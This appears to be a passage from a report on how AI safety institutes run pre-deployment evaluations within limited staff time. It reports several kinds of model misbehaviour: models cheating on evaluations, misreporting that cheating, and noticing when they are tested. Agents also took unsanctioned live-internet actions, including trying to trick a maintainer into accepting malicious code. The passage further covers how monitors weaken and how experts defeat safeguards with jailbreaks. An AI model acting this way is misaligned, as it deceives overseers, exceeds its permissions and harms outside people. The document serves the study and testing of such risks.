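All of these methods give the institute more calendar time but use more of its staff time. The imaginary institute tests 20 models a year, which takes each team 40 of its 44 available weeks. Spending one day on each of two early snapshots of every model would add 40 working days, or eight weeks, to each team's work. The load would rise from 0.91 to 1.09, and the institute would fall behind despite getting every model early.

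## How an automated test suite is run in a few days

The automated suites take up most of the first week of the ten-day calendar. Staff have already built the tasks and software, so they spend those days adapting the suite to the new model and running it. US AISI and UK AISI, as the two institutes were then called, published a detailed account of this routine in their joint report on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

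### From trial run to report

The institutes worked in four steps:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a set of development tasks and read through the results, looking for faults that might have held the model back.
2. They changed the prompts and test environments to fix those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote the report.

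Development tasks resemble the test tasks but don't count toward the score. AISI, for example, adjusted its hacking agent on separate challenges in the same format. If staff adjusted the agent on the test tasks, they might fit it to those particular tasks, and the score would overstate how well the model handles new ones.

Many of the faults come from the test setup, not the model's ability. In AISI's cyber tests, a change to the institute's own infrastructure made the agent's Python tool time out. The agent also had trouble with the target machine's name, which staff had stored in a system setting instead of the prompt. AISI found both problems only after the full run, and fixing them raised the scores. In other runs, the agent found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, so staff identified these cases by hand and counted them as correct.

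AISI has warned that a pass rate alone can understate what a model can do. Checking transcripts for faults that cause this is slow because a suite can produce thousands of them, many dozens of pages long. In AISI's case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff examined 6,390 transcripts for refusals, tool faults and other problems.

### Inside a single run

A run is the exchange between model and scaffold described earlier. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model reasons in writing and then proposes a command, which the scaffold runs in an isolated environment.

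The isolated environment for the cyber tests was a container, a sealed-off software system that many runs can use side by side on the same machine. It ran Kali Linux, an operating system with many security tools. AISI's prompts contained as little information as possible, sometimes only the address where the flag was hidden. The US institute stopped any command that took longer than 180 seconds and ended a run after 100 messages.

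Token use grows faster than the number of steps in a run, because the model has to reread the whole record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 100,000 tokens at the hundredth step and about five million over all 100 steps.

Software can check a flag, but other answers need judgment. To measure how much a model had helped with harmful requests, the US institute used an autograder, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. It scored answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally useful). An early version gave top marks to answers that staff thought weren't very helpful, so they graded 50 answers by hand and revised the autograder until it agreed with them more often.

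The final version of the grader gave the same score as the staff on 32 of the 50 answers and came within one point on 47. It would probably do somewhat worse on new answers, because staff had tuned it on those same 50. A grader this accurate can show that an attack on a model's safeguards works, but it is less useful for ranking two attacks of similar strength. The institute needed Anthropic's help to run the grader, a non-public version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals removed so that it would read harmful material.

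### Repeated attempts and Pass@N

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times. They often report Pass@N, the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of N attempts. This measure suits hacking tasks because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't.

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so:

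chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. If its chance on each attempt is 1 percent, it will fail all ten about 90 percent of the time.

The formula works for a single task but can be very inaccurate when applied to an average across tasks. In the US cyber tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 26.5 percent of attempts. Putting that figure into the formula gives a Pass@10 of 95 percent, but the actual result was 32.5 percent. The model solved some tasks nearly every time and never solved most of the others, so extra attempts added few new successes.

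### Why suites raise throughput

The US institute's cyber suite had 40 tasks, and staff ran each one ten times, for 400 runs per model. They also ran the suite on three older models for comparison, which brought the total to 1,600 runs. The institute's machine-learning suite had nine tasks in which the agent had to improve the accuracy or speed of a smaller AI model. The agent attempted each task five times, for 45 runs per model. Each run could last up to ten hours, not counting the model's response time, but most finished within four.

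If each of the 45 machine-learning runs took four hours and the institute did them one after another, they would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days. With enough machines to do them all at once, they would take four hours. The institute can't speed up expert sessions this way unless it finds more experts.

Reusing a suite saves even more time. If a suite takes 20 team-weeks to build and one team-week to run and check, testing a single model takes 21 team-weeks. Testing 20 models with the same suite takes 40, an average of two per model. A small team can therefore test many models, as long as the suite stays useful. Once every new model solves the same tasks, those tasks no longer show which models are stronger, and the team has to build harder tasks.

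Much of the reusable software is in *Inspect*, an open-source framework that AISI released in 2024. It has ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving models tools, holding long conversations and using one model to grade another. A companion collection has more than 200 tests that anyone can run on any model, but because the tests are public, developers may have trained their models on the answers.

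Inspect also makes it easier for institutes to share work. The US institute adapted its cyber and machine-learning tasks to Inspect for the 2024 tests, and the AI Security Institute later helped the US institute adopt open-source tools for isolating agents. Apollo Research switched from its own framework to Inspect after trying it for three months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built its testing platform on Inspect.

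A framework alone is not enough to run hundreds of agents safely. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the system, much of which each testing team had previously built from scratch. The Playbook has five parts:

- **Evaluate** covers the testing framework.
- **Isolate** explains how to contain agents according to the risk of the task.
- **Connect** deals with access to the developers' models, including records of who used them and what it cost.
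- **Run** covers the machines, data and computing that researchers work with.
- **Scale** explains how to host the largest open-weight models on very large computers.

A new institute could save months of engineering by copying this setup, but it would still need model access and specialists who can write good tasks.

### How much computing each attempt gets

Testers have to decide when to stop an agent that hasn't solved its task. One common limit is a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during an attempt. In 2024 the choice of limit seemed to matter little. Halving the message limit in the US cyber tests from 100 to 50 would have lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by less than 1 percent.

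The budget for each attempt matters much more with newer models. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models made better use of the larger budgets. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the models' abilities.

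Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with two million tokens might solve 30 percent with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 11 points would require 200 million tokens, four times as many.

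AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, explains why a fixed token budget limits the best models most. Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take an agent more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of cyber task the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. For the strongest models, the time horizon was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the larger budget, so the trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing only with the smaller budget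 would have underestimated both the newest models' abilities and the speed of progress.

The effect is much weaker in some other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, using the same scaffold throughout. They gave each model ten attempts per task and, in half of those attempts, told it whether its answers were right. When the record of a run grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond its usual level.

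| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

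The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI found that scores on the two software tests rose by about 25 percent when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. Scores on the medical test barely moved even with hundreds of times the usual budget. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks. All the results depend on one simple scaffold, and a better one might use the extra tokens more effectively.

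McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even that budget doesn't show the most the models can do. METR (2026) offers a sensible rule for such cases. A plain score is enough when a larger budget hardly changes it, but the measure has to account for the budget when it makes a large difference.

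For a small institute, time limits the token budget more than money does. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,600, which by IFP's estimate is roughly what an American institute would pay for two or three days of a specialist's time. But if every run used its full budget, the suite would need almost 18 billion tokens. At a rate limit of one million tokens a minute, that would take more than 12 days, longer than the ten-day window. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the suite would take about 15 hours.

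Many runs end early, so the real time would be shorter. But if a developer sets a low rate limit, testers may have to choose between fewer tasks, fewer attempts and smaller budgets. Adding machines doesn't raise this limit. It also can't speed up a single long run, because each step depends on the result of the last.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that still fail. The lowest point is a good guide to what an attack would cost a criminal with little money. It is less useful for measuring the most a model can do, because a well-funded attacker might pay for the rare late success.

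Testers must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split one attempt's token budget among ten attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once rose by 19 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models generally gained least from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. Tasks that need sustained work therefore still require a large token budget for each attempt, even when testers run many attempts.

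### Stopping early with optstop

If an institute can't afford large budgets for every attempt, it can try to save on repetition. Most suites repeat each item a fixed number of times, even when the first results have already settled the average score. AISI's open-source tool optstop ends such tests early. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works:

1. The tester groups the results, usually by model and type of task, and chooses how precise each estimate should be. The items must run in random order, so that a string of easy ones at the start doesn't distort the average.
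2. As results arrive, optstop estimates the success rate and calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true rate with a chosen probability, 97 percent by default. It does this for each item and for the group as a whole.
3. It stops repeating an item once that item's interval is narrow enough. It stops the whole group once the group's interval is narrower than the target, for example five percentage points from end to end.
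4. It can also stop if the interval is still wide but has almost ceased to shrink, because more runs would add little.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. This makes it continue for longer in case a rare success turns up.
6. If it never meets a stopping rule, the test runs to its planned end.

When testers use optstop live, Inspect queries optstop before each run and skips runs that are no longer needed. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the log lists everything skipped, so other staff can check the decisions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends starting either by applying optstop to finished results or by running the full test while optstop records when it would have stopped.

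Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repeats, or 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran them all and noted where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the trials, running 857 at the low end of that range and 54 at the high end. Stopping early would have changed the average scores by at most 2.2 percentage points.

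Stopping early avoids many trials, but an accurate average can hide the result that matters most in a safety test. In the setting where optstop would have stopped after 54 trials, it would have skipped at least 146 of the 200 items. If one of them was the only dangerous task the model could do, the test would have missed it. Optstop would also have stopped before trying every item in three other settings.

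The same problem can arise even when the test reaches every item. In the setting with low scores on pass-or-fail questions, optstop stopped after 318 trials, fewer than two per item. If a model had a 10 percent chance of solving a particular question on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once would be 10 percent with one attempt, 19 percent with two, and 65 percent with the planned ten. The safeguard for rare successes didn't apply because the average score was about 5 percent, well above its 1 percent threshold. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data.

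The intervals can also be too narrow. In Pilditch's simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true average 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. Optstop also cannot detect whether a model failed because of a broken tool or a small token budget, so it would stop once its estimate was precise, even if such a problem had made the score wrong.

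The nine settings used questions and writing tasks, so the savings may not carry over to long hacking runs. A suite with only five attempts per task also has less repetition to cut. The tool seems best suited to large, familiar suites where testers want an average to compare with older models. They could use the computing they save to run a few hard tasks with all the planned attempts and a much larger token budget.

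### Testing how a model behaves

Automated suites can also test what a model chooses to do. In April 2026 AISI published a study that ran Claude models through 297 scenarios to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. A test like this has no hidden flag, so its designers have to decide what would count as sabotage and then look for it in the model's actions, which is harder than matching a piece of text.

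Such tests need many scenarios because serious misbehavior may be rare. Suppose a model behaved well in all 297, and these were a random sample of the situations it would meet in use. The highest rate of sabotage consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/297) = 0.01

Even a perfect record would therefore not rule out sabotage in one case out of a hundred, which could mean many incidents at a company that uses thousands of agents. The true rate could be even higher, because invented scenarios are not a random sample of real work.

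Testers can give each new model the same scenarios, which makes comparisons between models easier to interpret. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on.

A drop in bad behavior is harder to trust than a rise, because the newer model may just be better at recognizing a test, as Sonnet 4.5 was. Adding scenarios would lower the 1 percent figure but wouldn't show how the model acts when it believes the situation is real.

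## The human work that automated tests still need

An automated suite can run overnight, but staff have to check the results before anyone can use the scores. They confirm that the tasks were solvable, find out how the model reached its answers, and make sure that no agent did anything outside the test. They also have to replace tests that have become too easy. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built.

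Harder tests can be expensive as well as slow to build. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder cyber test based on serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws could cost up to $1 million, a tenth of the US institute's yearly appropriation.

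Checking results takes up the time of the people who are hardest to hire, because a reviewer must know the subject and connect events far apart in a long transcript. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, argue that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts and the pace of new releases. At the imaginary institute, an extra half week of checking by each team on each model would be enough to keep the backlog growing, however fast the computers ran.

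### Cheating

Much of this checking is a search for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a task's goal by an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software for the answer. Each hacking task needs a clear scope because the model is supposed to break into something, which makes cheating hard to distinguish from permitted hacking.

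AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), and all five tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 37 runs. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, so an institute can't use a model's capability to predict how much checking that model will need.

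To find these cases, AISI used a language model as a monitor to review the reasoning and actions in each run and label both individual actions and the run as a whole. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because it misses some, AISI treats the published rates as minimums. AISI also couldn't see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which made the analysis harder.

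A model's score depends on how testers count the runs in which it cheated. Suppose a model honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 46, and passes the other 14 by cheating. Its score is 54 percent if the cheats count as successes and 40 percent if they count as failures. Leaving them out gives 40 out of 86, or 47 percent, which is probably too high, because models seem more likely to cheat on tasks they can't solve. Counting them as failures may be too low, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. To find out, testers have to close the shortcut and run the task again. That takes more model access, and Axios reports that testers often share a single rate-limited connection with other groups.

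Asking models whether they had cheated proved unreliable. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the cheating too, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore has people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised a published score. The review delays results, and in the worst case cheating can make them worthless. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

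Some cheating begins with the testers' mistakes. In one AISI cyber test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way around it and eventually ran code on an outside service, trying to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A person trying to solve the task by the intended route beforehand would have caught the error.

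### Choosing which runs to read

Five models with 475 runs each produce 2,375 transcripts. At half an hour per transcript, one person would need about 30 working weeks to read them. The US institute, then called CAISI, said it had tested too many models on too many tasks to review every transcript manually. Its staff built a system of AI reviewers on top of Inspect and used it to search past tests for cheating.

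AISI's general tool for this job is Inspect Scout, which it built with the software developer Meridian Labs. According to NIST, the US institute suggested features based on its own needs. Scout runs scanners on thousands of transcripts at once. Each scanner looks for one kind of event and produces results that staff can count. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use tools that aren't available. The remedy depends on the finding. If a model refused the task, staff might try again with better prompts, and if it called for a missing tool, they can add it.

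Staff still have to read a sample of transcripts before designing a scanner, to learn what the transcripts contain. After the scan, they have to check some of the results against their own judgment. One person can decide whether an agent wrote working code, but AISI suggests that several may be needed to judge whether an answer was harmful.

Staff should also read some of the runs that the scanner did not flag, of which GPT-5.4 had about 408. If reviewers read 100 of these at random and found no cheating, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate among unflagged runs was below about 3 percent, which could still mean a dozen missed cases. At half an hour each, the 67 flagged runs and 100 others would take one person about 84 hours, or two working weeks. That is about a third of the time needed to read all 475 runs, but it would still fill the ten-day window.

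Scanners of this kind help staff find the right run. In very long runs, staff also have to find the right passage, and AISI released an open-source tool for this, Transect, in October 2026. AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that a final score shows little about which approaches an agent tried, where it got stuck or how the test setup affected it. The tool puts a whole run on one timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens each step used. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing, with categories that staff define once for each family of tests. Reviewers can trace any label back to the original text.

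Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched helper agents 79 times, and together they produced almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all. The timeline showed that about three-quarters of the tokens went into writing and reviewing the paper. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. A further check against public registries couldn't confirm 18 of the paper's 46 references, compared with four of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. Those 18 aren't necessarily fabricated, but a reviewer would know to check them first.

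The labels can be wrong. The judging model classified each output five times and gave the same answer every time for about 82 percent of them. The report marks the remaining outputs, roughly 105, as doubtful so that reviewers can find them. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because a model can make the same mistake five times. The judging model also gave each output only one main label, so it may have missed hypotheses that came up in the middle of other work. The trial did not compare the labels with an expert's or measure how much time reviewers saved, so Transect's effect on throughput is still unknown.

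### Extra checks when a model recognizes a test

Staff also have to check whether a good result came from a model that had recognized the test. They can start by running Scout's scanner for this and reading the runs it flags. If a model mentioned being tested as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, in about one run in six, staff would have about 50 transcripts to read from a suite of 300 scenarios. The scanner can't detect that a model recognized the test if the model didn't write it down. To check for that, staff need to remove clues from the scenarios and see whether the behavior changes, which takes more design work and a second set of runs.

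Removing the clues is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Staff had taken some precautions, but the agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Automated monitors may also become less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehavior are weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. If that continues, a clean result from a monitor will be weaker evidence of good behavior, and staff will have to read more of the unflagged runs.

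### When agents acted outside the test

AISI paused cyber testing in 2026 after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test on July 28. Staff found that some agents had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. In the most serious case described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said several cases had come close to causing it.

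The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would act this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one chain, in which later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

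The agents reached the internet through access AISI had given them to download tools, not by breaking out of their isolated environment. As usual in its cyber tests, AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody was watching the test live. The activity began on July 25, and only general security monitoring revealed it three days later. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

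Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the follow-up took much longer. They reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading, contacted the people affected, and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. They also began to audit earlier tests for similar behavior. AISI disclosed the incident on Tuesday, August 4 (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026).

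AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests: tighten control of internet access, add monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and redesign the tests. The redesign includes checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On October 1, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing could resume. At 20 models a year, three or four new ones would have arrived in those nine weeks.

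The announcement covered only the first phase of the security work, and it referred to "most" testing, not all of it. Other questions took longer to settle. In August, AISI was still working out the scope of an independent review with METR, and it could not tell when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI published a further investigation of Mythos 5's behavior on October 23.

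### Safety, realism and time

Cutting off the internet makes a cyber test safer but less like a real attack. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an offline score may understate what a model could do. Staff can install tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. But an offline score is also easier to trust, because the agent can't search the web for the solution. AISI chose to allow limited internet access in its cyber tests, with detailed network controls and a rule that staff must justify any access. It already used such network controls in its other tests.

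Live monitoring creates work during the test. If a suite has 400 runs and the monitor raises an alert in 14 percent of them, someone has to deal with 56 alerts. At 15 minutes each, that is 14 hours, or nearly two working days. Stopping a run at the first alert is safest, but staff lose the result and may have to start again. Blocking only the flagged action lets the agent continue, but gives it a clue that someone is watching.

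Checking that tasks are solvable involves the smallest trade-off. It makes scores more accurate, and because faulty tasks contributed to both the attempt on AISI's infrastructure and the July incident, it also makes agents less likely to look for forbidden routes. The checks take specialists' time, but most can be done before a model arrives.

Suppose all these precautions add one working day per team to each model. At the imaginary institute, that comes to 20 days, or four weeks, a year for each team. A nine-week pause takes more of the cyber team's time than two years of these precautions, so the precautions save that team time if they prevent one pause every two years. But the extra day raises the load from 0.91 to 1.00, which leaves no slack.

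The institute could limit the staff time needed by running the full suite offline and allowing internet access only for a few of the hardest tasks, with a person watching. Running those tasks both ways would also give a rough measure of how much ability the offline tests miss.

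## What experts do in hands-on sessions

The specialists who check automated runs also work with models by hand in several ways. In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that a round of tests takes one to two weeks with some expert work and several weeks with full expert sessions. The table uses those estimates for probing, and its other times come from individual tests.

| Form of work | What the experts start with | What they learn | Time |
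|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based probing | A plan divided into steps | How much the model helps with each step | One to two weeks for a limited round, several for a full one |
| Goal-based probing | A broad aim | How far the model can get, and by what route | The same |
| Task-based probing | A task the model has failed | How much human help it needs to succeed | Part of a one- to two-week round |
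| Attacks on safeguards | Requests the model should refuse | How much effort it takes to get answers | 10 minutes to over 7 hours per successful attack |
| Uplift study | Volunteers and a task | How much better people do with the model | 8 weeks of laboratory sessions in one large trial |

### Scenarios and goals

Scenario-based probing takes every model through the same steps of a plan, so the institute can compare models. Goal-based probing, which starts from only a broad aim, can reveal a route that nobody would have thought to write into a scenario. But two specialists may take the same model in different directions, which makes their findings hard to compare.

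Hands-on sessions can also show less improvement than test scores suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on the US institute's hacking challenges and on a test of finding software weaknesses. When the institute's cyber specialists worked with the model, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. They used the version meant for launch and switched to one with fewer refusals when it declined to help. Their sessions included choosing targets, which hacking challenges can't test because they supply the target. A model can evidently solve more test problems without becoming much more useful to a specialist. But "marginal" is a judgment with no margin of error, and a few sessions could easily miss a real improvement.

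In biology, the US institute and other parts of the government looked at whether GPT-5.5 could help experts in invented national security scenarios. They found no broad increase in dangerous abilities over a version of GPT-5 trained without refusals.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, partly through open-ended conversations. The later version outscored all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests. In conversation, the models recognized high-risk requests and gave only short, general answers, though they reasoned well about experiments and conflicting research. The conversations therefore showed both how much the models knew and how much of it they would share. SecureBio was still critically concerned that the model might help expert users plan something dangerous, because it had not tested how easily a determined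 user could get around the refusals.

### Helping a model through a failed task

An automated hacking test records only whether the model found the flag. The joint US AISI and UK AISI report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes how the British testers looked further into failures. They used task-based probing to find the least knowledge or work a person must supply for the model to succeed.

Testers can help a model with part of a task to see whether it can do the rest. One way is hinting, in which testers put part of the solution in the prompt. If the model can't break into a system, for example, they might describe the system's weakness in detail and see whether the model can exploit it. The other is trajectory intervention, in which a tester steps in during the run. The tester can approve the agent's next action, edit it, ask for a different one or offer guidance. When the agent gets stuck or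 goes off course, the tester corrects it and lets it continue.

Two models that each fail a task ten times out of ten can differ in how much help they need to succeed. One may succeed as soon as a tester points out which program to examine, while the other still fails after the tester has explained the weakness and written most of the attack code. The first could be far more useful to an attacker with a little experience, who could supply the hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to the second model, since it failed all three tasks that AISI probed by hand in 2024, even with help.

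Probing can also make a model look too capable. Testers have to know the solution to give hints, so they may help the agent in ways a real attacker couldn't. A result is easier to interpret if the testers record exactly what hints they gave and how much skill a person would need to work them out alone.

Interventions occupy a specialist for the whole run. In the US cyber tests of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never solved 27 of the 40 tasks. Probing each of those failures for two hours would take a specialist 54 hours. Hints take less of a specialist's time because staff can write them in advance, from vague to detailed, and have software run every version. The AI Security Institute has also suggested splitting hard tasks into smaller parts and awarding points for each. The points show how close a model came to succeeding, and nobody has to take part in the run.

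If testers have to rescue the agent at the same point in many runs, the scaffold may be at fault, and improving it also takes expert time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of concentrated experiments in which staff changed a cyber agent's prompts, tools and design. Its success rate on practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens that an unoptimized one needed. Two weeks is as long as the entire ten-day testing window, so an institute has to do most of this work before a new model arrives and then adapt the scaffold to it.

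### Hours needed to defeat safeguards

A jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. In its first two years, AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. All of those systems would have failed a pass-or-fail test, so the hours experts spend finding a universal jailbreak are a more useful measure.

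UK AISI compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. Several companies had recently added layers of protection, including separate systems that monitor conversations as they happen. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

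The 40-fold difference comes from comparing just two models, and progress elsewhere was uneven. Simple, widely available attacks still worked on some equally recent models. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker than those against biological misuse, sometimes in the same model. Open-weight models were especially hard to defend because whoever runs them can remove the protections.

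How long an attack takes also depends on what the developer shares. For AISI's tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so testers could examine others separately. An ordinary attacker has none of this, so an attack that takes AISI a day could take someone else much longer. AISI measures whether the model complied, so a specialist still has to judge whether the information is correct and whether a novice could use it.

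Testing stronger safeguards quickly uses up expert time. If an institute searches for a universal jailbreak in four subject areas on each model, then repeats the search in every area after each of two rounds of repairs, it runs 12 searches per model.

| Time per attack | Time per model | Time for 20 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| 7 hours | 84 hours | 1,680 hours |

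At 40 hours a week, the work grows from one week a year to 42 weeks, nearly a full year for one specialist. Repeat attacks might go faster because the experts know the system, or slower because the developer has fixed the easy weaknesses. If safeguards became another 40 times harder to defeat, a single attack would take 280 hours, or seven weeks of one expert's time. In most access windows, the institute could then report only that its experts had found nothing in the time available. Readers would need to know how many hours the experts had spent, because finding nothing in two days is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in two months.

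AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows that access can also be the limiting factor. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

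AISI had the experts and an attack ready to try again, so it could probably have run at least a basic check quickly with a correctly configured version. Without that check, the six-hour figure applies only to safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and AISI has no comparable figure for the safeguards OpenAI launched. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every confirmed serious cyber attack from separate tests by outside experts. That is encouraging, but those tests can't show whether the updates stopped AISI's attack.

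Six hours is close to the seven it took to defeat safeguards on biology requests in AISI's earlier comparison. Safeguards outside biology had usually been much easier to defeat, so strong protection may be spreading to cyber requests, at least at OpenAI. If so, AISI's experts will need most of a day to find an attack for cyber requests too, when they might once have needed much less.

### Why uplift studies rarely fit before release

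An institute needs an uplift study to find out how much a beginner would achieve with a model's help, because an expert session can't show this. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers can use the model and usually give the rest only the internet. The uplift is any difference in success between the two groups beyond what chance would produce.

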